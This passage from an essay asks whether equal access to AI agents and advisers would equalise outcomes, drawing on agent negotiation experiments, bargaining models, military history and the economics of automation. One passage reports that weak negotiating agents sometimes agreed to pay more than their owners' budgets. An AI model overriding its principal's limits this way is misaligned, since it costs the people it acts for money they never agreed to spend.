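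More reasoning can even save money. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar computer games that they must learn without instructions. In a basic set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The whole test cost $38,166 at low effort and $26,098 at maximum, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves.

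ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, then repeated it with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The model now scored between 97% and 100% at every reasoning level, even with reasoning switched off, and maximum effort was again the cheapest. Better software removed almost all of the difference in scores between low and high reasoning effort. If everyone has such software, it replaces a resource that only some people could afford. However, the games had fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

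Users can also buy speed. Anthropic charges twice the normal price for Claude Fable 5.2 answers that arrive up to 2.5 times as fast. A faster answer about a leak is hardly worth the extra money, but it could matter to two buyers competing for the same cheap flat.

### 950 agents and an enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its biologists had asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Beside the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme, one agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern that resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool.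 Anthropic said that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by his team. The team had studied these enzymes for four years and discovered the pattern more than a year earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). They had also used Claude regularly for the past three years and shared key results with it, and Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*,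 Anthropic acknowledged that other researchers had already identified the enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

If the agents found the pattern without help, a company with enough of them repeated in a day what had taken a small university team much longer. If the scientists guided the search more closely than Anthropic described, the result is weaker evidence of what large numbers of agents can do. No evidence has established that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Either way, the agents produced a lead, and nobody yet knows what the system does. Finding out requires experiments, which a user who could afford 950 agents but had no laboratory could not run.

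Some scientific work needs a lot of computing power beyond what the model itself uses. Claude has designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, as many drugs do, using free programs that anyone can download. But one version of the experiment gave it up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips within two days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. That is equivalent to about 260 chips running continuously. A researcher with the same model and programs but less computing power might be unable to repeat the work.

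### The same model as adviser and as agent

An AI agent differs from an AI adviser even when both use the same model. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played trading games in groups of three. They traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, so a swap could benefit both sides. Everyone played one game in which an AI system recommended moves, one in which it commented on moves they had planned, and one in which they could let it move for them. They could also ignore it. When the model traded only with copies of itself, it did better than groups of people.

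In an earlier experiment with the same game, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain. Letting players delegate moves added 8 percentage points, the commentary added about 3 and the recommendations added less than 1. Only the gain from delegation looked larger than chance would explain, and it no longer did after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Yet 44% of players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, and only 19% would choose to delegate.

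Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference to how players used the advice. Players often changed or ignored good recommendations and went back to cautious, even-looking swaps, while agents made the better offers. Even players who made their own moves seemed to trade better in games with agents, perhaps because the agents' offers gave them better options. Players had only 60 seconds per turn, of which the model used about ten, so people with more time might have followed the advice more often. In other situations, an agent will make mistakes that a careful user would have caught.

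This means that giving everyone the same agent could achieve more than giving everyone the same adviser. Similarly, a lawyer did more for the Massachusetts tenants than explain the law. But the agents in the trading game needed only permission to act, while a tenant's agent would also need money for a deposit.

### Anthropic's employees trade with each other

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when some people have stronger agents than others. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and how their agents should behave. The agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

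Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know which models were used, or which market was real, until they had answered a survey about all four. The real market used only Opus. Its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

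Stronger agents got better prices. Anthropic compared sales of the same items in different markets. On average, an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while in another market Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. These extra deals may not have hurt anyone else, because a deal that would otherwise not have happened can benefit both sides.

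Anthropic points out that the agents chose their own deals, so Opus may have looked better partly because it found better opportunities. All the participants worked for an AI company, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its more expensive model is worth paying for.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed some dissatisfaction. Still, buyers who pay $2 too much for a used book cannot see the price a better agent would have got, so they have little reason to complain, switch to a better agent or ask a regulator for help.

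Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found similar differences in simulated sales of cars, electronics and homes. They gave one agent the buyer's budget and the other the seller's wholesale cost, and compared pairs of models on 39 sales that every pair had completed. When the buyer's agent was weaker, the buyer paid up to about 2% more than when both agents were strong. When the seller's agent was weaker, the seller received 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst case. On these figures, an ordinary person with a weak agent would lose more selling a car to a dealer than buying one.

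The weakest agents also broke their owners' rules. One small model agreed to pay more than the budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for the strong model, mostly when the budget was low. People with little money who can afford only a cheap agent would be the most likely to suffer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones presumably make fewer such mistakes, though that would not necessarily shrink the difference between strong and weak agents.

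### The same agent with different instructions

Even if everyone had access to the same agent, they would still instruct it differently. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for agents that would buy or sell a used Toyota. Everyone had the same goal, the same facts about the car and as many practice runs as they liked. The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated in person.

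Much of this variation was associated with differences in the instructions and the people who wrote them. Owners' characteristics, such as gender and personality, accounted for about 17% of it, although the agents had no information about their owners. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. They call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

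Anthropic found nearly the opposite. Its employees' requests for aggressive bargaining had no clear effect on prices, while the model mattered a lot. These results may not conflict, because the experiments differed. Anthropic set up its agents from employees' answers to interview questions, whereas Imas and colleagues' participants wrote a whole strategy themselves, and the two experiments used different ranges of models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) treats the owner, the instructions and the company that supplies the model as separate sources of variation, and any of them could have the largest effect in a particular market.

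A superhuman adviser would probably reduce the differences that come from instructions, because it could interview each owner and write the instructions itself. It would replace the owner's skill at writing them, much as the call-centre tool replaced a skill. Owners would then differ mainly in what they bring to the bargaining.

### Equal agents, unequal owners

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties would divide something if both bargained perfectly. Each party has a fallback, meaning what it gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks as large as possible:

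maximise (x − a)(y − b), where x + y = 100

Here x and y are the two shares of a total of 100, and a and b are the fallbacks. The solution gives each party its fallback plus half of whatever remains:

x = a + (100 − a − b) / 2

Suppose the property company has a fallback of 40, because it could let the flat to somebody else, and the tenant has a fallback of 0. Subtracting the fallbacks from the total of 100 leaves 60, which the two split equally, so the company ends up with 70 and the tenant with 30. Better advice for both does not change this, because the solution already assumes that neither makes a mistake.

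Unequal agents would make the division more unequal. If the company's better agent won it two-thirds of the remaining 60 instead of half, the company would have 80 and the tenant 20. Giving both the same agent would reduce the gap from 60 to 40, and that 40 would come entirely from the fallbacks.

Advice can matter more when it changes the fallbacks. If the adviser finds the tenant an alternative worth 20, such as a vacant flat or a grant, the split becomes 60 to 40 in the company's favor. If it also finds the company something worth an extra 20, the split returns to 70 to 30. If it instead doubles each side's original fallback, the company's rises to 80 and the tenant's stays at 0, so the company gets 90 and the tenant 10. The split depends on the difference between the two fallbacks, much as in Hirshleifer's difference formula for contests.

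The tenant does better if the agents find a way to increase the total. For example, the tenant could save the company an expensive contractor by repairing the leak in exchange for a longer lease. If the total grows to 140 and the fallbacks do not change, the company gets 90 and the tenant gets 50. Both gain 20, so the ratio of the company's share to the tenant's falls from 2.3 to 1.8.

Nash's solution can be applied to the used-car experiment, in which the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. It predicts a price of $20,000, and the agents often split the difference equally, although many other negotiations ended with no deal. If the buyer had found a dealer who charged $20,000, the predicted price would have fallen to $19,000. But Imas and colleagues gave everyone the same fallbacks, so their experiment did not test how much real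 agents respond to unequal ones.

In another standard model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, fallbacks matter less. The parties take turns making offers, and both lose something with each delay. If they lose equally from delay and can make offers quickly, they divide the total about equally. The company's alternative worth 40 then makes no difference, because the company would give up 50 to take it. A good adviser would tell the tenant that the company's threat to walk away is empty, which would help a tenant who might otherwise have believed it.

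But delay rarely hurts both sides equally. If the company loses 1% of what is at stake each week and the tenant loses 4%, the company gets about four-fifths in Rubinstein's model. The company can leave a flat empty for months, while the tenant has to live under the leak. The two models differ on which circumstances matter, but in both, equally skilled bargainers get different amounts when their circumstances differ. An adviser might make waiting easier for the tenant, for example by finding an emergency repair fund, and agents could help many tenants coordinate.

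### What falling prices would change

The cost of reasoning is falling quickly. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on an earlier version of the index at $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic then priced Fable 5.2 a fifth lower per token than Fable 5.1. If this continues, reasoning that only a large company can afford today may soon cost a tenant very little.

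The best available reasoning can become more expensive at the same time. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It used fewer tokens, but at maximum effort a task still cost about 60% more, for a score six points higher. Someone who wants to match the best-equipped opponent may therefore not pay less each year, even though last year's quality gets cheaper.

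Cheaper reasoning evens out results on problems that become easy, but money remains an advantage on the hardest ones. In the earlier example, the two users could afford ten and 500 attempts. If the price falls to a tenth and both spend as much as before, they can afford 100 and 5,000. On the problem that one attempt in 100 solves, the poorer user's chance of success rises from 10% to 63%, while the richer user was already almost certain to succeed. On the problem that one attempt in 10,000 solves, their chances rise to about 1% and 39%, so the richer user is still about 40 times as likely to succeed.

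In a race, a lower price may not narrow the gap. If two laboratories search for the same molecule and only the first to find it gets the patent, a laboratory that makes 50 attempts for each one by its rival will win about 98% of the time. That stays true if both can afford ten times as many attempts. In correspondence chess, by contrast, most players can afford computers good enough to draw, so extra hardware now wins very few games.

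A company that could afford the best reasoning two years before its rivals might use that time to buy land, sign customers or file patents, and it would keep these after the price fell. A later price drop also wouldn't help a tenant whose hearing is next week.

Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continuing inequality in the most valuable uses. They consider "universal basic agency" a promising proposal. It would entitle everyone to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people could afford better or more numerous ones. How good the agent would have to be depends on the task. A modest guaranteed agent might soon be as useful as the company's for the tenant's legal questions, but it would do much less for a small laboratory in a patent race. Neither the guarantee nor a lower price for agents would give the tenant another flat to move to.

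## Military knowledge that is open to all

Much of the knowledge needed to fight a war is public. Armies publish manuals, historians describe past battles, and ordinary books and journals contain a good deal of weapons science. If states were weak mainly because they lacked this knowledge, its spread should have made military power more equal.

### A weapon on paper

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, secretly began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country with limited resources could design a credible nuclear weapon without secret information. The laboratory gave the task to a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and allowed them to read only unclassified literature. Three years later it judged their design credible, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute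 that has published the declassified records.

When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done this, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, suggested they could not. The participants were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and few people could have used the public literature so well.

The physicists also did not build anything. The National Security Archive calls access to nuclear material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Producing the material takes specialised industry, a lot of money and a government that can keep a large project going for years. The Archive still thinks secrecy about weapon design is justified, since it can be a barrier without being the main one.

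### Two dictators who failed

Iraq and Libya tried to build nuclear weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reconstructed their programmes from documents and interviews with scientists and former officials. Libya failed badly. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, she writes that Iraq came dangerously close to a breakthrough before the ceasefire that ended the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work.

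Braut-Hegghammer argues that both rulers had weakened their states to keep power for themselves. Saddam Hussein split Iraq's government into rival fragments, and Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions to create what he called a "stateless state". Neither could then supervise a complicated project properly. According to a summary of one of Braut-Hegghammer's talks by VCDNP (2017), a research centre in Vienna, almost every initiative in Libya stalled, mainly because the programme could not find enough people, while officials believed they were only five years from a bomb.

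A reviewer for The New York Review of Books gives more weight to what Saddam and Gaddafi wanted. Libya had oil money and Iraq had both money and scientists, but both leaders were ambivalent about nuclear weapons and cared more about preserving their regimes. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that neither made the programme his top priority, and thinks Iraq might have succeeded in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. The explanations overlap, and two cases are too few to separate them.

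On either account, better technical advice would not have been enough. An adviser could have told Gaddafi that he needed working ministries and trained staff, but he probably knew that already, and strong institutions might have threatened his hold on power. Unlike the tenant, who lacks money through no choice of their own, Gaddafi had destroyed the resource he lacked and had reasons not to rebuild it.

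### Tactics that anyone can study

Ordinary land warfare provides a longer record. By the end of the First World War, armies had learned how to attack without being slaughtered by machine guns and artillery. Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2006) calls their methods "the modern system". Soldiers spread out, use cover and hide. Small units move on their own initiative while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and infantry, tanks and artillery work together. Commanders defend in depth, keep reserves and concentrate forces only where they mean to break through.

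Armies have been able to study these methods since 1918, but many still cannot carry them out. Biddle says the system is extremely complex and requires painful political and social compromises. For example, a ruler who fears a coup has good reason not to train junior officers to act without orders. The skills also fade without constant practice, which makes such an army far more expensive than a large force of barely trained conscripts, according to Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'*.

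Biddle argues that weapons have become deadlier since 1918, but mostly to soldiers who expose themselves. In his account, each new generation of weapons has therefore widened the gap in real power between states that can use the modern system and states that can't, even though knowledge of the system is public. When both sides can use it, results have changed surprisingly little.

Biddle tested the argument on two battles in which the balance of weapons and numbers should have easily decided the outcome. In March 1918 conditions strongly favoured the defenders, but the Germans broke through the British lines. In Normandy in July 1944 they strongly favoured the attackers, but the British failed to break out. Biddle's theory predicted both results correctly. He also used a military computer simulation to refight a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War seven times, changing either the technology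 or the way the two sides fought, and the results also supported his theory. Before that war, nearly all the experts had overestimated American losses, most by more than a factor of ten. Biddle thinks they had counted Iraq's weapons without considering how well its army could use them.

Biddle also ran statistical tests on three databases of wars and battles, but he had to rely on indirect measures because none of them recorded how armies fought. *On the Production of Victory* (2002), a study of battles from 1600 to 1973, found that larger numbers remained crucial throughout. Biddle would reply that numbers matter only if the soldiers survive long enough to use them. In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, Michael Beckley argues that how well a country's forces fight depends mainly on its economic development, rather than its politics, culture or education system. This may partly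 overlap with Biddle's finding, because rich countries can afford the constant training. Neither critic thinks the losing armies lacked published advice.

### Who adopts a new way of fighting

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that once states know about a military innovation, who adopts it depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to change its recruitment, training and operations. He calls the ability to make such changes organizational capital. He expects an armed force to have more of it if it defines its job broadly, spends more on experiments and is younger, because old organizations tend to be rigid.

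He examined four innovations. The last column of the table follows Chavez, in a review also called *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

| Innovation | Money needed | Organizational change needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most navies stopped competing, sided with the United States or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | They widened the gap between the major powers and the rest, though falling costs later let in new states |
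| Battleships | Medium | Medium | Germany gained on Britain, which had to replace a large and suddenly outdated fleet |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

The Soviet Union had the funds and employed naval experts who had learned from Germany's experience, but it never built an aircraft carrier comparable to the American ones, according to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Part of the problem was that running a dominant navy takes a lot of organization.

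Horowitz concludes that expensive innovations reinforce the existing balance of power, while cheap ones threaten it. If an innovation requires a lot of organizational change, the first adopter keeps its advantage for longer. Free military advice would be among the cheapest innovations, so by his reasoning it could help weaker states, but only those whose armies could change enough to follow it.

One problem with the theory is that organizational capital is hard to observe. A *Book Review* argues that Horowitz never defines it properly, so one might conclude that a state had enough of it just because the state succeeded. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum on international security, think that the size of a terrorist group would be a better measure than its age. The *Book Review* also points out that Horowitz neglects how badly states want a weapon. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons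 despite having one of the poorest economies in the world.

Braut-Hegghammer's cases seem to contradict the table. Horowitz rates nuclear weapons as organizationally easy, yet Iraq and Libya had money and lacked the organization to build them. Horowitz and Braut-Hegghammer may be measuring different things, since an army needs to change little to own a nuclear weapon, but a state needs competent institutions to make one.

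The *Book Review* also makes a point that matters more for equal advice, which is that Horowitz counts whether a state has adopted an innovation but ignores how much of it the state has. The Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, but we learn little about their relative power from that.

### A thousand soldiers against eight hundred

The engineer Frederick Lanchester described the effect of numbers mathematically in 1916. Suppose that two forces, A and B, can all see and shoot at each other, and that each soldier puts a fixed number of enemies out of action per day, a for soldiers in A and b for soldiers in B. Then

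A loses b × B soldiers a day, and B loses a × A soldiers a day.

As both forces shrink, one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

a × A² − b × B² = constant

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives the square law for two forces, A and B, by dividing one force's rate of loss by the other's and integrating. The result is a constant equal to A's strength minus B's, where a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. If the constant is positive, only B can fall to zero, so A wins. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people.

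If forces of 1,000 and 800 are equally effective, the larger wins with 600 left, because 1,000² − 800² = 600². If both sides' effectiveness doubles, both terms double, so the larger force still has 600 left but wins sooner. The table assumes that each soldier initially puts one enemy out of action every ten days, except where noted.

| Change | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | The 1,000, after 11 days | 600 |
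| Both sides become twice as effective | The 1,000, after five and a half days | 600 |
| Only the 800 become twice as effective | The 800 | 374 |
| The 800 catch the 1,000 in two separate groups of 500 | The 800 | 374 |

Good advice can reverse the result if only the smaller side has it, as in chess. It can also help the smaller side attack while its enemy's forces are divided, which MacKay gives as a standard lesson of the model. But if both commanders have the same adviser, the larger force will presumably know to stay together.

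Equal advice still helps the smaller side if it was behind in skill. Suppose the 1,000 soldiers were twice as effective as the 800 at first and would win with 825 left. If advice brought the 800 up to the same level and taught the 1,000 nothing new, the 1,000 would still win, but with 600 left. They would lose 400 soldiers instead of 175, and some governments would not start a war if they expected to lose that many.

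Real battles rarely follow the square law. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on data from land battles, none of which could establish the law, and adds that Lanchester himself did not think it applied to ground combat. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that neither the square law nor its two main rivals fitted those battles particularly well, and that with the right numbers all three gave about the same result. The best case for the law is the American capture of the Pacific island of Iwo Jima in 1945, where it accounts for 99% of the variation in the figures, according to Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*. But the rival laws account for 90% and 94%, so even this battle does little to distinguish the square law from them.

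The number of survivors depends heavily on the version. If soldiers fire at an area without seeing their targets, strength depends on numbers alone, and the 1,000 win with 200 left. With values that MacKay reports from an analysis of many battles, only about 60 would be left. In all versions, doubling both sides' effectiveness changes only how long the battle lasts. The ratio formula for contests behaves the same way, and both conclusions depend on the assumption that advice multiplies what each soldier does. Real soldiers also respond to deadlier fire by hiding and spreading out, as Biddle says, and their skill at doing so varies widely.

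### Cheap drones

The strongest evidence against this comes from the war in Ukraine. Russia is the larger and richer country, but small drones have let Ukraine inflict heavy losses on it. Ukraine's Defence Ministry said in October 2026 that drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. In September, drones caused 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, or about 70%, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

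These figures are Ukraine's own count of Russian losses. The ministry says that it has video of each hit, but outsiders cannot check the totals and Russia does not publish its own, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026). There is less doubt that tanks have become rare near the front because much cheaper drones can find and hit them up to 20 kilometres away.

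Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, put the average cost of killing or wounding one Russian soldier at $1,050 in autumn 2026 and $859 in November alone. His units reported 50,289 Russian casualties and 82 deaths of their own that autumn, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026).

Weaker forces elsewhere have also imposed costs on their enemies. Dar (2026), in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics*, uses examples from Ukraine, the Middle East and South Asia to argue that long series of cheap attacks can wear down an opponent's expensive defences and strain its economy. According to The National's *How cheap weapons are changing the balance of military power* (2026), American stockpiles have reportedly been shrinking in the US-Iran war, although Iran has also suffered heavy losses.

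Horowitz expects cheap innovations to threaten established powers, so his theory accounts for drones better than it first seems. Drones count against the claim that resources always decide the outcome, but he never made that claim.

### Knowledge or cheap equipment?

Neither side in Ukraine knew something about drones that the other did not, which makes it harder to say what made the difference. In *The Democratization of War in the Age of the $500 Drone*, Reed describes serving as an American volunteer in a Ukrainian trench in 2022, under artillery fire and with few anti-tank weapons. Reed already knew that the unit needed a drone to see past the edge of the trench, but the unit lacked one. A civilian could buy a small drone for roughly $500, while a single Javelin anti-tank missile cost $80,000 by an earlier estimate that Reed quotes.

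A $500 camera drone can find targets, but it does not destroy a tank. In May 2022 a Ukrainian drone confirmed that Russian troops were building a bridge across the Siverskyi Donets river, and Ukrainian artillery then shelled the crossing. The cheap drone was valuable because the army already had guns and people who could aim them quickly.

Knowledge of drone warfare has also spread to both armies in Ukraine, and good ideas about drones evidently do not stay with the weaker side for long. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that drones now cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides. It also reports that in 2026 Russia has tried to impose an all-out air war with conventional and jet-powered drones, and that Ukraine has developed other drones to intercept them. The United States has likewise expanded its own drone forces in response to Iran's tactics.

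Cheap equipment probably did more than knowledge to narrow the gap, because it let Ukraine do for thousands of dollars what had once cost millions. But a low price helps only a state that can produce drones in huge numbers, get them to the front and keep changing them. *Cheap To Fight, Hard To Win* (Indian Defence News, 2026) reports that Ukraine has hundreds of manufacturers that constantly revise their designs, and that each drone's value depends increasingly on the networks that combine its pictures with satellite images and other intelligence. Ukraine's procurement agency ordered four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025, according to *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (Mediafax, 2026).

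Ukrainian units also earn points for confirmed hits, which they can exchange for more drones and other equipment, so the most effective units become better equipped. Russia has access to the same tactics and could copy this scheme too. But if Ukraine's account is right, Russia could not quickly stop Ukraine from killing or wounding Russian soldiers at a cost of about $1,050 each.

The advantage of cheap attacks may shrink as defences get cheaper. Indian Defence News describes a change from cheap attacks on expensive defences to a race in which both sides need large quantities of affordable weapons. Such a race would favour the side that can manufacture more, usually the richer one.

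Indian Defence News summarises an argument by a retired Indian air vice marshal, Prashant Mohan, that drones have made war far cheaper to fight but "no easier to win". But inflicting heavier losses on an attacker still gives a weaker state real power, because it may be enough to make a stronger one stop. It is less useful for retaking land. Ukraine wants both to halt the Russian advance and to recover the territory Russia occupies, and cheap drones seem to have helped it much more with the first.

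## Whether good enough advice could supply the missing resources

Ukraine built up its drone forces during a war, so weaker parties can evidently acquire resources they did not start with. This depends partly on knowing how. Land records, satellite pictures and army manuals did not provide that knowledge, but an adviser could tell the tenant with the leak which lender to approach, how to start a tenants' association and which councillor would take up the case. If the tenant gained resources that way, the earlier cases would be a poor guide to the long run.

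But the company can ask the same adviser how to stay ahead. The tenant can close the gap only if their resources grow by a larger percentage than the company's.

### Borrowing on a good plan

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser finds a plan that costs 100 and has an even chance of bringing in 300 or nothing. Somebody with 100 to spare would make an average profit of 50. Somebody with no money could borrow the 100 from a lender who wants an average return of 10%. The lender would get nothing half the time, so it would have to ask for 220 if the plan worked. The borrower would then keep 80 if it worked and nothing if it failed, or 40 on average. The richer person could have earned 10 by lending the money out, so the plan adds an average of 40 for either of them. If credit worked this well, the plan would be worth as much to the poor as to the rich.

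Lenders often want collateral, something they can take if the borrower does not repay. One reason is that they cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. Equal advice should help with this, because the lender can ask the adviser too. Another reason is that they cannot be sure what the borrower will do with the money. A borrower who has put in nothing of their own has less reason to work hard on the plan, because they lose little if it fails. An adviser cannot watch the borrower's accounts, though an AI agent could.

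Equal advice also weakens the borrower's bargaining position, because the lender can ask the adviser where to invest 100 and get the same plan. If a thousand people can offer to carry it out, the lender can pick whoever accepts the smallest share, and the borrower's 40 shrinks towards what they could earn elsewhere. This is Teece's argument again, with the lender as the owner of the scarce asset. Borrowers can keep more if lenders compete for them, or if the plan depends on something only they have, such as a shop in the right place or the trust of their neighbours.

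A forum essay, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, imagines an extreme case in which everyone gets the same powerful AI at the same moment and tells it to earn as much as possible. The agents think alike, so they would soon take the good openings. In a field such as advanced chipmaking, which requires enormous capital and years of know-how, the leading firms would know exactly how far they could raise prices without attracting a newcomer. Firms run by agents could also grow without becoming slow or careless, because agents can copy themselves. The fastest-growing firm would therefore buy or beat the rest, and who owned it would depend on starting capital and early luck.

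However, the essay also predicts that agents will often find ways around an asset that somebody has cornered, for example by discovering new copper deposits. They might get around the giant firm in the same way, and competition law could restrain it, but whoever looks for new copper still has to pay for the search.

### The same return on unequal sums

Even if everyone could invest on the same terms, the gap would not close. Suppose one person starts with 900 and another with 100, and the adviser earns both of them 20% a year. After ten years, they have about 5,573 and 619. The ratio is still 9 to 1, while the difference has grown from 800 to about 4,950. The table compares this with three other cases.

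| Over ten years | Started with 900 | Started with 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn 20% a year and spend nothing | 5,573 | 619 | 9 to 1 |
| Both earn 20% and spend 10 at the end of each year | 5,313 | 360 | 15 to 1 |
| The richer earns 20%, the poorer 15% | 5,573 | 405 | 14 to 1 |
| The richer earns 20%, the poorer 50% | 5,573 | 5,767 | about equal |

The second case is probably the most realistic, because everyone has living expenses. Spending 10 a year uses up half of the poorer person's first-year return but only a small part of the richer person's. In the last case the poorer person catches up, but only by earning two and a half times the richer person's rate of return for a decade.

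Small investors have some advantages. A profitable corner shop can transform the life of someone with little money, but it is too small to interest a billionaire. Large investors, however, can buy into firms that small investors can't. Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that some of the fastest-growing firms are private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Much of a modern firm's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge, and only large investors can afford to investigate it. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could make such firms easier to value, or make it easier to pool small savings, but they doubt that the gap in returns between large and small investors would disappear.

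If AI systems did the investing, advice would be close to equal, because everyone with the same budget for it would get equally good advice. A personal talent for investing would then no longer matter. This would remove one advantage of the rich, who can hire better managers, but it would also remove one way for a poor person to become rich.

### When machines can do the work

Most people's main resource is their own work. As Trammell and Patel note, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for the past 75 years or so, because they could import equipment and know-how and put underused workers to better use. That is good evidence that knowledge can help people gain other resources, but this growth depended on poor countries already having plenty of workers.

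Work has also given people without money a way to compete with people who have it, because talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX came to dominate the launch business. Talented people are rare, outsiders find it hard to recognise them, and many care more about a mission than a salary. Since 2024 some writers on AI have argued that this will change. If AI can do the work of the best engineers, anyone with enough money can run as many copies as they like, and an investor could start hundreds of companies without persuading founders to join. Money would then buy results more reliably, and people without it could no longer offer their talent instead.

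Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion through the economics of capital, meaning machines, buildings and everything else productive apart from labour. They think the French economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds little. As machines became plentiful, each one earned its owner less, and the workers who used them earned more. Capital's share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between about 20% and 40%. If machines no longer needed workers, this correction would stop, and nearly all income would go to the machines' owners.

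Trammell and Patel illustrate the result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It is 0.42 for incomes in the United States before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63. They suggest the coefficient could settle at about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, because people would start from very unequal holdings. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%.

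In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall to nothing, because that would require machines to replace people perfectly in every task or capital to keep growing for ever. People add machines only while the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, the next machine must earn more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Faster progress raises this threshold because it makes existing machines obsolete sooner. Capital's share might therefore rise to 60% or 70% and stay there, which would leave workers with some bargaining power, though much less than they have now.

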